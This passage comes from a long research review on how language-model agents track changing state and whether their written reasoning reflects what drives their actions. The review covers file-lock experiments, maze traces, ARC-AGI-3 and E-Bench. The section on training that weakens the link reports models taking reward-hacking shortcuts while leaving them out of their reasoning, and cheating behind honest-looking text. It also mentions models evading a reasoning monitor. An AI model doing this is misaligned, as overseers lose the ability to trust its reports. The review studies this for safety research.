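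For Qwen3-8B without reasoning, the notes themselves raised unsafe moves from 10 to 31. The same kind of note helps while it is accurate. In another 75 cases, the note correctly described the file as locked and reduced the agent's moves of that file from 19 to 3.

Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning and notes moved the newly locked file only once. In 36 of the 75 cases it instead checked whether the file was locked, which is sensible when the file's status is uncertain and a check is available.

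All 21 of Qwen3-8B's remaining errors concerned files whose lock had also flipped earlier in the episode. In 11 of them, the model wrote that the lock had flipped "again" and still concluded that the file was unlocked. The researchers then labelled every announcement with the command it followed, and told the model that each line described a separate event. In a fresh run, the labels cut unsafe moves from 26 to 13, but they had no clear effect when the model answered directly. Part of the difficulty seems to be telling two similar announcements apart, which a developer can reduce by numbering events in the log.

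### Filler, borrowed reasoning and a perfect table

Reasoning gives a model both more text to compute with and better information, and either could explain the gain. To separate the two, Mouseli and Moayedi took another 400 saved moments per model and inserted different text just before the command. The table shows violations out of attempts.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
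| nothing | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| dots, as many as the reasoning had tokens | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| reasoning from a different episode | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| correct table of every lock and location | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| the model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

The dots made no difference, which fits the theory of written steps, since a row of dots gives the model more positions to compute at but no intermediate results to build on. Fluent reasoning about the wrong files did not help either, so the benefit depends on the information the reasoning contains about the current episode.

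The most surprising result came from the table of locks, an oracle that showed the model the correct value of every lock. Qwen3-8B still broke the rule in 32% of its attempts. It committed more violations in total than with no help (32 compared with 21) because it made fewer lookups (18, down from 155) and more moves (148, up from 79). The model could read the table correctly when asked about a lock, but it often moved a file that the table listed as locked.

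Supplying the state worked much better in the ALFWorld experiment by Wang and colleagues, where an agent looking for a knife only had to learn where the knife was. An agent can't choose an action from a lock value alone. It has to combine the value with the rule about locked files, the file's location and the goal, and a model that answers directly can't write out this reasoning. The experiment with locked files did not test a table followed by reasoning, so it does not show whether the two together are better than reasoning alone.

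### Reasoning written for a different history

If the action depends on the reasoning, changing the reasoning should change the action. To test this, the researchers built pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. They let the model reason about each version, then swapped the reasoning between the two.

With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file, and it moved the unlocked one in 45 of 114 pairs. When given the reasoning from the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, and Qwen3.5-9B did so in 41 of 104. When the reasoning was held fixed, changing the history changed whether the model moved the file in at most two pairs. Written reasoning does not always reflect what led a model to its answer, but here it almost completely determined the next action, even when it contradicted the facts in the prompt. A single wrong conclusion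 in the reasoning can therefore cause a violation.

Changing only the explicit statements of the lock value in the model's own reasoning, for example from "locked" to "unlocked", had much less effect. Only one pair showed a change in whether the model moved the file. One edited text listed alpha.log as unlocked but still included an instruction not to touch it, and the model left the file alone. The model apparently acted on the plan at the end of its reasoning, and the state written above it had little influence.

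These pairs required no tracking because the lock never changed. In another set, the file's lock changed once after the opening message. The next table shows how often each model moved the file.

| | Qwen3-8B, file now locked | Qwen3-8B, file now unlocked | Qwen3.5-9B, file now locked | Qwen3.5-9B, file now unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 17 | 4 | 98 | 13 |
| Own reasoning | 4 | 37 | 7 | 12 |
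| Number of pairs | 122 | 122 | 303 | 303 |

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B both acted on the old value and moved the locked file more often than the unlocked one. Reasoning reversed this for Qwen3-8B, which is the study's clearest evidence that reasoning improves tracking itself. With reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B moved locked files much less often but got no better at recognising the files it was allowed to move. A low violation rate alone may not distinguish these two results, because an agent that rarely moves any file also rarely moves a locked one.

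### Asking the agent what it believes

Mouseli and Moayedi inspected the agent's beliefs in the simplest way, by asking the model at the saved moments whether each file was locked. They compared the model's scores for the two answers and measured how often a locked file got a higher score for "locked" than an unlocked file did. On this measure, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 0.99 on files that had not flipped since their value was last stated, but only 0.28 on files whose stated value was out of date. Guessing would score 0.5, so the model usually gave the old value. Its own reasoning raised the score on outdated values to 0.77. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.56 on outdated values with or without reasoning, barely better than guessing, even though reasoning made its actions much safer.

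The answer and the action also seem to draw on different parts of the prompt. The researchers ran pairs of histories, with the file locked in one and unlocked in the other, then copied internal activity from one run into the other at chosen words. In Qwen3-8B's middle layers, copying activity at the words of the question reproduced up to 72% of the difference in the answer. Copying activity at the words of the history reproduced up to 57% of the difference in the tendency to move the file, but at most 19% of the difference in the answer.

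A classifier may be able to read a state from a model's internal activity even when the model makes little use of that information in that form. One classifier could tell a locked file from an unlocked one almost perfectly, yet changing the activity along the direction the classifier used shifted the model's answer by at most 2% of the full effect. The same caution applies to Okcu and colleagues' grid experiment, which judged actions against a state decoded from the model's activity.

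An agent can thus have the correct value and still take an action that conflicts with it, or act safely even though its answers about the state are no better than guesses. The size of the state-tracking gap depends on whether researchers measure answers or actions, and actions matter more for an agent that changes files.

### Supplying the state, the next step or a shorter history

The lock experiment supplied the state at single moments. Rakhsha and colleagues did so at every turn, in ListWorld and two other environments. In TreeWorld, the agent searches a branching tree for a node with a given value by asking for the children of one node at a time. In GridWorld, it crosses a grid to a goal while avoiding holes that add to its costs. A program can work out the best moves in all three, so the researchers could provide three oracles:

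- The planning oracle describes a small next task that lies on an optimal route.
- The state oracle describes the current state, such as the agent's position in the grid.
- The history oracle deletes the earlier turns and leaves only the description of the state, so it works only together with the state oracle.

Most kinds of help raised success, but the most useful kind depended on the environment. In ListWorld, deleting the history helped most, because it removed old item numbers that were correct a few turns ago and that the agent would otherwise have to ignore. In GridWorld, the planning oracle helped most. The state oracle hardly helped, perhaps because a position is easy to work out from a list of moves. Deleting the history lowered success in GridWorld, possibly because the agent could no longer see where it had been.

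The state oracle had its largest effect in TreeWorld. The agent learns more about a fixed tree as it explores, and the hard part is remembering which branches it has not yet explored. The gain is therefore evidence about keeping track of a search, and it may not apply to tracking changes to files.

Larger models succeed more often and so have less room to improve, which makes it hard to compare gains across sizes. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore gave larger models longer tasks. In ListWorld and TreeWorld, they chose lengths at which every model succeeded about 30% of the time. The larger models never did that badly in GridWorld, so the researchers used tasks with about 75% success there. After this adjustment, larger models gained more from the state oracle than smaller ones. The planning oracle helped all sizes about equally. Deleting the history helped the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters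 but harmed those with 14 and 32 billion.

This could mean that size improves other skills faster than state tracking, so that tracking becomes the main obstacle for a larger model. Another possible explanation is the adjustment, which gave larger models longer tasks with more changes to follow, so a correct state would save them more work. Larger models may also be better at using a hint, and Rakhsha and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on the model following the information it receives. The results can't distinguish between these explanations, but they show that a 32-billion-parameter model still benefits from being told the state once the task is long enough.

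The oracle also helped more here than the table of locks did in the file system. One likely reason is that these agents wrote step-by-step reasoning before every action, so they could work out what the supplied state implied.

However, the researchers kept Qwen3's thinking mode off because token limits had reduced performance in preliminary runs with it on. They also tested Gemma 3 and GPT-4o, which are not reasoning models, in ListWorld. The study is therefore good evidence about prompted chain of thought, but not about what reasoning training adds.

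### Games without instructions

All the models in these two studies are far weaker than the current leading models, which have made great progress in another set of simulated environments, the 135 puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation introduced in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or, in some games, undo its last move. It isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by playing. Each game has several levels that build on one another.

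The score rewards efficiency. For each level that the agent completes, it is roughly

(actions a typical successful human took / actions the agent took)²

so an agent that needs 100 actions where a human needed ten earns 1%. Later levels count for more, and the benchmark averages the results over all games. Human testers could solve every game, while the best of the leading models at launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Scores then rose quickly.

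| Model | Date | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games only | July 2026 | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The other rows use hidden games, which are harder than the public ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the hidden games with the standard set-up. The GPT-6 Astra figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the 100% score for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize's figures for both set-ups.

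OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the reasoning behind them. The set-up also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI's adapted set-up kept the private reasoning and, when the conversation grew too long, replaced older material with a summary. These two changes tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games and cut the amount of text it wrote to about a sixth.

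The Decoder reported that ARC Prize defended its set-up by arguing that every developer's model should face the same conditions. ARC Prize now publishes scores for both the standard and the adapted set-ups. The standard score measures how well a model does when it must choose what to write down, while the adapted score is closer to how OpenAI's own products run.

Reasoning effort made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's scores in the standard set-up, where the model kept losing its earlier work, but almost none in the adapted set-up, where it didn't. In the standard set-up, it scored 35.2% with reasoning effort at "none", 17.5% at "low" and 62.7% at the maximum. In the adapted set-up, it scored 96.7% at "none" and between 98.0% and 99.9% at every other setting.

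If the "none" setting switches off private reasoning, the model had none to carry over, and the gain of more than 60 points at that setting must have come from how the adapted set-up handled the rest of the conversation. The model may also have reasoned in its visible replies. ARC Prize did not test the two changes separately, so the cause remains uncertain.

By contrast, keeping old reasoning hardly mattered over eight turns in the lock experiment, where agents never lost an observation and episodes were far shorter. The tasks also differ in how long information stays true. In ARC-AGI-3, the agent mainly discovers rules, such as what a key does, which hold for the rest of the game, while a lock value can be out of date two commands later. Keeping old reasoning is safer when it mostly records rules than when it records the environment's current state.

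### How much ARC-AGI-3 tests state tracking

State tracking is only a small part of these games. The agent sees the whole grid after every action and nothing changes between its actions, so it can read most of the state directly, as a person can read a chessboard without knowing the earlier moves.

The early failures also came more from misunderstanding the rules than from losing track of state. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games by the two models, both of which scored below 1%. Most often, a model noticed what an action did but failed to work out what that meant for the game. In one game, Opus 4.7 had learned by its fourth step that one key rotated a container and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined the two to paint the target pattern. Both models also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout,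 and they sometimes won a level by luck and carried a false theory into the next.

Agents still have to track some state in these games. The foundation's own checking software represents a game's state as the visible frame plus some hidden variables, so the frame does not always determine the full state. An agent also has to remember how far it has got with a plan. GPT-6 Astra's notes recorded the turn number, the player's position and direction, whether the player was carrying anything, and the lengths of moving parts, all in its own shorthand. These notes suggest that the model keeps an explicit record of the state when it can, but it is hard to tell how much it relied on them without a version of the games that hides the grid.

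The scores below 1% in March therefore were not evidence of a large gap in state tracking, and the 100% in November does not show that newer models have closed one. The lock task and ListWorld test state tracking much more directly, but the published results on them cover only small or older models. Nobody appears to have tested GPT-6.2 Astra in a file system where the lock values are hidden.

Some of the most successful game-playing agents keep their records outside the conversation. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open model with 176 billion parameters. The agent tests its guesses with short runs of actions, then stores confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files that remain available when the context window fills up. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. The competition's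 games and conditions differ from those used to test GPT-6 Astra. Frieder credits the score to many design choices together, so how much the files contributed is unknown.

GPT-6 Astra went further when it could run code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote programs to find routes, plan fights, predict where the patrols would go, and compare its predictions with what the game showed. This comparison can reveal an error in the predicted state before the agent acts again, whereas the lock agents could carry a wrong conclusion from their reasoning straight into a command.

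## Whether the state written in the reasoning is the one the model uses

In the file-lock study, the agents' commands followed their written reasoning almost completely, even when Mouseli and Moayedi had swapped in reasoning from a different history. If every model worked this way, a developer could read an agent's reasoning to find out which state it was acting on. In other experiments the link between the text and the result is much weaker, though they don't all test the same thing. A written state can be wrong, the action may not depend on it, and the model may have used information that it never wrote down.

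*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) recommends evaluating whether the steps in a trace are correct (its validity) separately from how far the written reasoning reflects the information the model relied on (its faithfulness). Reasoning can be unfaithful because the model ignored what it wrote or because it left out something it relied on. The table applies three checks, one for validity and one for each kind of unfaithfulness, to the earlier example, in which january.txt is still in the work folder because the attempt to move it failed.

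| State the agent writes | What the agent does | Is the written state correct? | Does the action depend on it? | Did the agent use something it left out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| january.txt is still in work | cancels the deletion for that reason | yes | yes | no |
| january.txt is in archive | deletes the files in work for that reason | no | yes | no |
| january.txt is still in work | deletes the files anyway, following a plan it wrote earlier | yes | no | no |
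| january.txt is in archive | lists the folder first because of a standing instruction it doesn't mention | no | no | yes |
| january.txt is still in work | tries the move again, partly because of a notice it doesn't mention | yes | yes | yes |

Researchers can check whether the written state is correct just by comparing it with the environment. To test whether the action depends on the reasoning, they change the reasoning and see whether the action changes. To find influences that the reasoning omits, they change the input and look for cases where the action changes but the reasoning doesn't mention why.

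### Correct answers after invalid steps

Reasoning in ordinary language is hard to check line by line because many sentences can reasonably be read in more than one way. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training small transformers from scratch on reasoning that a program can check. The models learned to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. In the training data, each path followed a record of how A*, a standard search program, had searched the maze. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and always picks the one with the lowest sum of distance travelled so far and estimated distance to the goal. The record shows every cell added to or removed from the list, so the list is a state that changes at each step. A checking program replays the record and rejects it if any step is illegal, such as entering a wall or removing a cell that was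 never on the list.

After training on 500,000 mazes, a model with about 380 million parameters found a correct path through 80% of new mazes of the same kind, and 98% of those paths followed a valid trace. In a smaller experiment, with 50,000 training mazes and traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, the agreement between valid traces and correct paths weakened as the mazes got harder.

| Length of the A* record, in tokens | Mazes with a correct path | Valid traces among correct paths |
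|---|---|---|
| up to 1,000 | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000–3,500 | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500–4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000–4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

Of the 500 mazes in the hardest group, the model solved about 81, and about 39 of those solutions followed an invalid trace. Longer traces give more chances for error, but that explains only part of the decline in validity. If errors were equally likely at every token, validity would fall from 88% at about 2,250 tokens to roughly 78% at 4,250, well above the observed 52%.

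Valmeekam and colleagues then shuffled the traces, so each training maze came with the record of a search through a different maze. A model trained on paths alone solved 10% of new mazes, one trained on correct traces solved 80%, and one trained on shuffled traces solved 83%. The difference was larger for models trained on a more open type of maze. On cave-like mazes from another generator, the model trained on correct traces solved 62% and the one trained on shuffled traces solved 95%. Mixing a small share of shuffled traces into correct ones lowered accuracy, but it recovered as the share increased. They conclude that traces have to be consistent to help, but don't have to be correct.

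In the file-lock study, by contrast, reasoning about a different episode did not help. Those models had learned from ordinary text, in which reasoning usually concerns the problem at hand, while the maze models had learned from traces unrelated to the mazes. Whether a model relies on the content of its reasoning therefore seems to depend on its training. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the maze data gave largely similar results, so the maze finding isn't limited to tiny models.

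The maze task also differs from state tracking in that its answer is a path written out move by move. The model can therefore keep track of its position in the answer itself, even if the trace before it is useless. A model that has to report just the final contents of a file can write intermediate states only in the trace.

Reinforcement learning did not reliably improve the traces either. For the model trained on the more open mazes, accuracy on such mazes rose from 56% to 89%, but the share of correct answers that had valid traces fell from 81% to 43%. The share of mazes in which it produced both a valid trace and a correct path therefore fell from 46% to 39%. For the other model, validity stayed near 98% on familiar mazes. Reasoning training that rewards only results can evidently improve a model's answers without making its written states more accurate.

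### Answers in the model's internal activity

A model may also have settled on an answer before it starts to reason. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tested this by training simple classifiers to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity just before the first word of reasoning. The table shows the range of the classifiers' scores across five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

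| Task | Score before any reasoning |
|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 |
| Social situations | 0.99–1.00 |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 |

Models did worst on logical deduction without reasoning, and gained most from reasoning on it. The paper's explanation is that the models worked out these answers while they reasoned. State tracking over more than a few changes is probably similar, since most models answering directly soon fall to chance on it. Even a high score does not prove that the reasoning has no effect on the answer. The model's activity may contain information that the model makes little use of, as with the classifiers in the file-lock study, and a model that leans towards an answer at the start can still change it.

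*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) tested whether a model's internal activity can lead to the right answer even when its written reasoning is wrong. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each attempted 1,319 school maths problems twice, once reasoning step by step and once told to give only the answer. The researchers then copied the internal activity at a single word of the reasoning into the direct-answer run and let the model continue. Llama solved 9% of the problems directly and 85% with reasoning. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one copy led to the right answer, including nearly all those where the written reasoning had failed.

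That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers tried every word of the reasoning at about half the model's layers. A trace of 150 words or word pieces in a 32-layer model gave more than 2,000 attempts, and only one had to succeed. Successful attempts were also much sparser when the written reasoning was wrong.

Many of the copies may have worked by prompting the model to reason through the problem again, without containing the answer. In Llama, copies from verbs succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 13% for the numbers that went into a calculation, and copies from early in the reasoning succeeded more often than later ones. Copies from verbs and names often led the model to write out a new solution. Random activity of the same strength worked in only 21% of the cases where a copy had succeeded. This rules out simple disturbance as the main cause, but random activity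 contains neither a stored answer nor a cue to start reasoning, so the control can't separate these two explanations. The experiment shows that a model can fail in its written reasoning and still be able to solve the problem.

### Hints that models used but did not mention

Omissions are easiest to detect when researchers know what influenced the answer. In 2025, Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions and looked at the cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only about a quarter of these cases, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026). The Japanese edition, 科学なるほど新聞's *AIの「考え中」の文* (2026), gives 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and reports that Claude's reasoning was about 1.4 times as long on average when it left the hint out, so saving space doesn't explain the omissions. Claude often went through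 the options one by one and reached the suggested answer as if by its own work.

Both models are now old. Using a hint also takes almost no computation, since the model only has to copy it. Tracking 50 changes to a file takes much more, so a model benefits more from writing some of it down. But agents also often come across information they can copy. An agent might take a file's location from a stale note and then write a convincing argument for that location without mentioning the note. A developer who read only the reasoning would look for a mistake in the argument and miss the note that caused the error.

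### Reasoning as stored state

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue that these results are less puzzling if reasoning text is a place to store the state of a computation. They compare a language model to a person who has to solve a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. The words are essential to the solution but needn't explain it, because the person does most of the thinking between words and writes only what will be useful later.

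In symbols, if Sₖ is the text after k words and M is the model, then

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where ⊕ means adding the new word to the end. Models also keep some of their internal activity from earlier words to save time, but they could recompute all of it from the text, so it adds no information.

Levy and colleagues illustrate the argument with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. To get the next number, a program multiplies pairs of earlier ones and adds up the products, so 42 is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. The program needs only the earlier numbers to continue, but they don't reveal this rule. A second program could calculate two numbers at a time and write down only every other one. A third could add ten to every number it writes and subtract ten whenever it reads one, writing 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. A reader would think each number was wrong, although the program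 would use them correctly.

An agent could do the equivalent by writing down only every fifth state of a folder, or by using private abbreviations. GPT-6 Astra's shorthand notes in ARC-AGI-3 were a mild case of private abbreviation. *State over Tokens* shows what is possible but does not measure how often it happens. In the counting and file-lock experiments, the models behaved in line with the plain meaning of what they had written, although neither experiment tested for a private code.

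### How much a model can compute without writing

The argument for trusting written reasoning is that a model's layers can do only a limited number of steps in sequence, so a task that needs more steps has to use the text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) quantifies this limit as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do in sequence without passing through something a person can read.

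To calculate it, they treat the whole process of generating text as one large circuit and mark the readable points, which for an ordinary transformer are the tokens. They then look for the longest path that doesn't pass through a marked point. Several circuits can do the same job, so the formal definition uses the shallowest:

depth(f) = the smallest possible length of the longest path, among circuits of reasonable size that compute f

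"Reasonable" here means polynomial in the number of parameters, which excludes giant lookup tables. Each gate combines at most two numbers, so adding n numbers takes about log₂ n rounds. A toy network with one input, two layers of four units and one output has a depth of at most nine. The first layer takes two steps, a multiplication and an activation function. The second takes four, because it also has to add four numbers, which takes two rounds. The output takes three, a multiplication and two rounds of addition.

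Nobody can search every possible circuit for a large model, so the published figures are upper bounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated them by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open Google models, and wrote a program that gives quicker but looser bounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applied such a program to newer models.

| Model | Bound by hand | Bound by program |
|---|---|---|
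| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | 14,856 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | not reported | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma, if its intermediate steps are readable | not reported | 23,571 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are not | not reported | 608,016 |

DiffusionGemma revises a block of text over many rounds instead of writing one token after another. Its bound changes by a factor of about 26 depending on whether the intermediate versions count as readable.

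Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a rule for deciding which points in a model's computation count as readable. A point counts if the model first learned to produce ordinary human material there, such as text or code, and if developers have not since added new kinds of output or made the model treat the tokens as some other kind of data. It still counts after normal reinforcement learning, even if that training makes the text illegible in practice. Opaque serial depth measured this way has grown slowly in recent years, mostly in line with the number of layers. The paper also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, who put the depth of the company's present frontier models, including Astra, "within a factor of two of GPT-4". The recent gains of leading models therefore can't have come mainly from longer computation between readable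 points. That could change with designs that pass internal activity instead of tokens from one step of reasoning to the next, because the depth would then grow with the length of the reasoning.

Longer histories barely raise the limit. The limit calculated by hand for Gemma 3 27B is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T for a text of T tokens, so going from 100 tokens to 100,000 adds about 200, or less than 2%. If the number of sequential steps in a task grows with the history, the model will eventually have to write out intermediate steps.

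Many state-tracking tasks don't grow that way, because a model can combine the changes in parallel, as with the eight swaps. In theory, a model never has to write these states down if the history fits in its context window. The argument is stronger when the number of values keeps growing and each depends on earlier ones, as in a large spreadsheet, because no general shortcut is known. Even then, the bound matters only when the chain of dependencies is long. The bound also doesn't translate directly into a number of changes, since most of the depth comes from long sums inside each layer.

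The running-sum tests showed that trained models need to write out their reasoning much sooner than theory requires. When a model gets a task right with written reasoning and almost always fails without it, the model probably depends on what it writes. Models also seem to have trouble hiding this reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite stress tests on tasks that models could do well only with written reasoning, in which the models struggled to stay accurate while evading a monitor that read the reasoning.

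Even reasoning text that the model needs can have gaps. If the model writes down only some of the states, a mistake between two written states may not show up in the text until several changes later. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a readable point is only a snapshot of part of the computation, and Levy and colleagues take the same view of reasoning text.

### Training that weakens the link

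Training can unintentionally teach a model to leave things out of its written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning too. Shortcuts here are ways to earn the reward without properly doing the task. The model could therefore reduce the penalty by not mentioning a shortcut, even if it took one.

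The measurements come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. At the end of training, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning remained informative, though less than before.

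OpenAI had seen a similar effect in 2025. According to Naru News, a monitor given only a model's actions caught 60% of one kind of cheating on tests, and one also given the model's reasoning caught 95%. When the researchers penalised another model for its reasoning, it still cheated, though less often, and its reasoning no longer mentioned cheating.

Training pressure can make written reasoning misleading even when it doesn't target shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models learned to cheat while writing about solving the task properly when their training included a KL penalty. This common technique discourages a model from drifting far from its earlier behaviour. One possible explanation is that honest-looking reasoning was closer to what the models had written before training, and so incurred a smaller penalty.

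None of these experiments measured statements about an environment, such as whether a file is locked, but the same mechanism could affect such statements. Suppose an agent loses reward whenever it writes that a file is locked and then moves it. It can avoid the penalty by leaving the file alone, or by moving it without writing that it is locked. If the second is easier to learn, the trace will contain fewer visible contradictions, but the agent will move locked files just as often.

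### What a reader can infer from an agent's trace

A state written in the reasoning is evidence of what the agent believes, and the evidence is stronger when the next action makes sense only if that state is true. An agent that writes that january.txt is safely in archive and then deletes every .txt file in work almost certainly acted on a false belief. The evidence is stronger still if the history is too long for the model to follow without writing and its developers have not trained it on the content of its reasoning.

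When a model writes a wrong state in its trace, the error becomes part of the input to everything it writes next. The error may not have caused the agent's action, though, since an agent may follow its written plan and ignore the state above it, as in the file-lock study. To test whether the error mattered, a developer can correct the state, let the model rewrite the plan that follows, and see whether the action changes.

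A wrong state in the reasoning also doesn't show why the model got it wrong. Comparing the trace with the tool outputs can show whether the information was available, but not that the model was unable to work out the right state, since it may succeed on another attempt.

Even when the reasoning describes the state correctly, the model may not act on it. The agent in Okcu and colleagues' grid correctly reported a wall and then walked into it, so a developer who measured the state-tracking gap from the reasoning alone would have missed the failure. A missing statement is even weaker evidence, because models often use information without mentioning it. Actions and the environment's records are therefore a better basis for measuring the gap, while the reasoning is most useful for finding where a run went wrong. The error began no later than the first wrong state in the trace, but the model may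 have lost track several changes earlier without writing anything down.

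## Results on tool-use benchmarks that check the final state

Many benchmarks for tool-using agents grade only the records the agent leaves behind, not its reasoning. The agent works in a simulated shop, calendar or file system, and when it stops, a program compares the final state with the one a correct run produces. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou et al., 2026) simulates a game platform, a music service and a meeting scheduler, with about 76,000 database rows in total. A model with full access to the database first carried out each of the 323 tasks, and the researchers stored every row it added, changed or deleted. The agent being tested must make exactly the same changes using only the product's ordinary tools, such as searching for songs or booking a room. A task takes 25 row changes on average and up to 221, and a single wrong row counts as failure.

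Checking only the final state shows that an agent failed, but not why. Suppose a user wants the 12 unavailable songs among their favourites copied to a playlist, and three agents all miss the same song, leaving identical databases. One agent read only the first page of the favourites, and the song was on the second. Another read every page but misunderstood what the user meant by "unavailable". The third got an error message for the song and carried on as if it had copied it.

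Only the agent that ignored the error lost track of a change. The agent that stopped at the first page wrongly believed it had seen every favourite, and could have corrected this with one more call. Its mistake therefore belongs to the state-tracking gap too, but reasoning about the songs it had already read would not have revealed the missing one. The agent that misunderstood the request may have failed despite being right about every fact in the database. An agent can also be wrong about the state and still pass, if none of its actions depended on the mistake.

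### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Zheng and colleagues gave each model three tries at every task, each with a fresh copy of the database. Average success is the share of all tries that succeed. A stricter measure counts only the tasks on which all three tries succeed.

The two measures can differ a lot. If a model has a 74% chance of success on every try at every task, it succeeds on all three tries for 0.74³, or about 41%, of tasks. If it instead always succeeds on 60 tasks out of 100 and has a 35% chance per try on each of the other 40, its average is still 74% (60 + 0.35 × 40 = 74), but it succeeds on all three tries for about 62% of tasks. The stricter measure therefore shows whether failures are spread over many tasks or concentrated in a few.

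The table gives results for six of the eleven models. In the last two columns, the agent could also write and run programs that called the product's tools.

| Model | Average | At least one of three | All three | Average with code | All three with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.8% | 87.6% | 58.8% | 77.6% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.0% | 83.0% | 57.6% | 77.2% | 66.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 84.3% | 50.8% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
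| Grok 4.5 | 66.1% | 80.5% | 52.3% | 69.2% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.6% | 64.7% | 22.0% | 62.5% | 40.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34.5% | 53.6% | 17.3% | 47.7% | 25.4% |

The tests predate the GPT-6 models, so the scores are a baseline rather than a current limit. Kimi K3 never solved 12.4% of the tasks and solved another 28.8% only some of the time. More than half of its failed attempts were on tasks it solved in another attempt. This pattern looks more like occasional slips than a fixed limit on the model's ability, but a slip can happen while tracking changes, searching for data or interpreting the request.

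Writing code raised every model's average score. A program can page through a list to the end, store the matching songs in a variable and add them one by one, so the model no longer has to keep track of them in text. With code, agents made an average of 16 tool calls per task, down from 60. The gains were largest on tasks that involve filtering by several conditions (10.6 points) or retrieving all the data (10.1), and smallest on those that depend on exact thresholds (7.6). Programs read more completely, calculate more accurately and keep better records, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of each. Most of the percentages with code are consistent with a total of 284 tasks rather than 323, so the two conditions may not cover exactly the same tasks.

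E-Bench ran every model at its highest reasoning effort, so it has no comparison with reasoning switched off. It also included only one model from each developer, which rules out a clean comparison of model sizes.

### Overall progress

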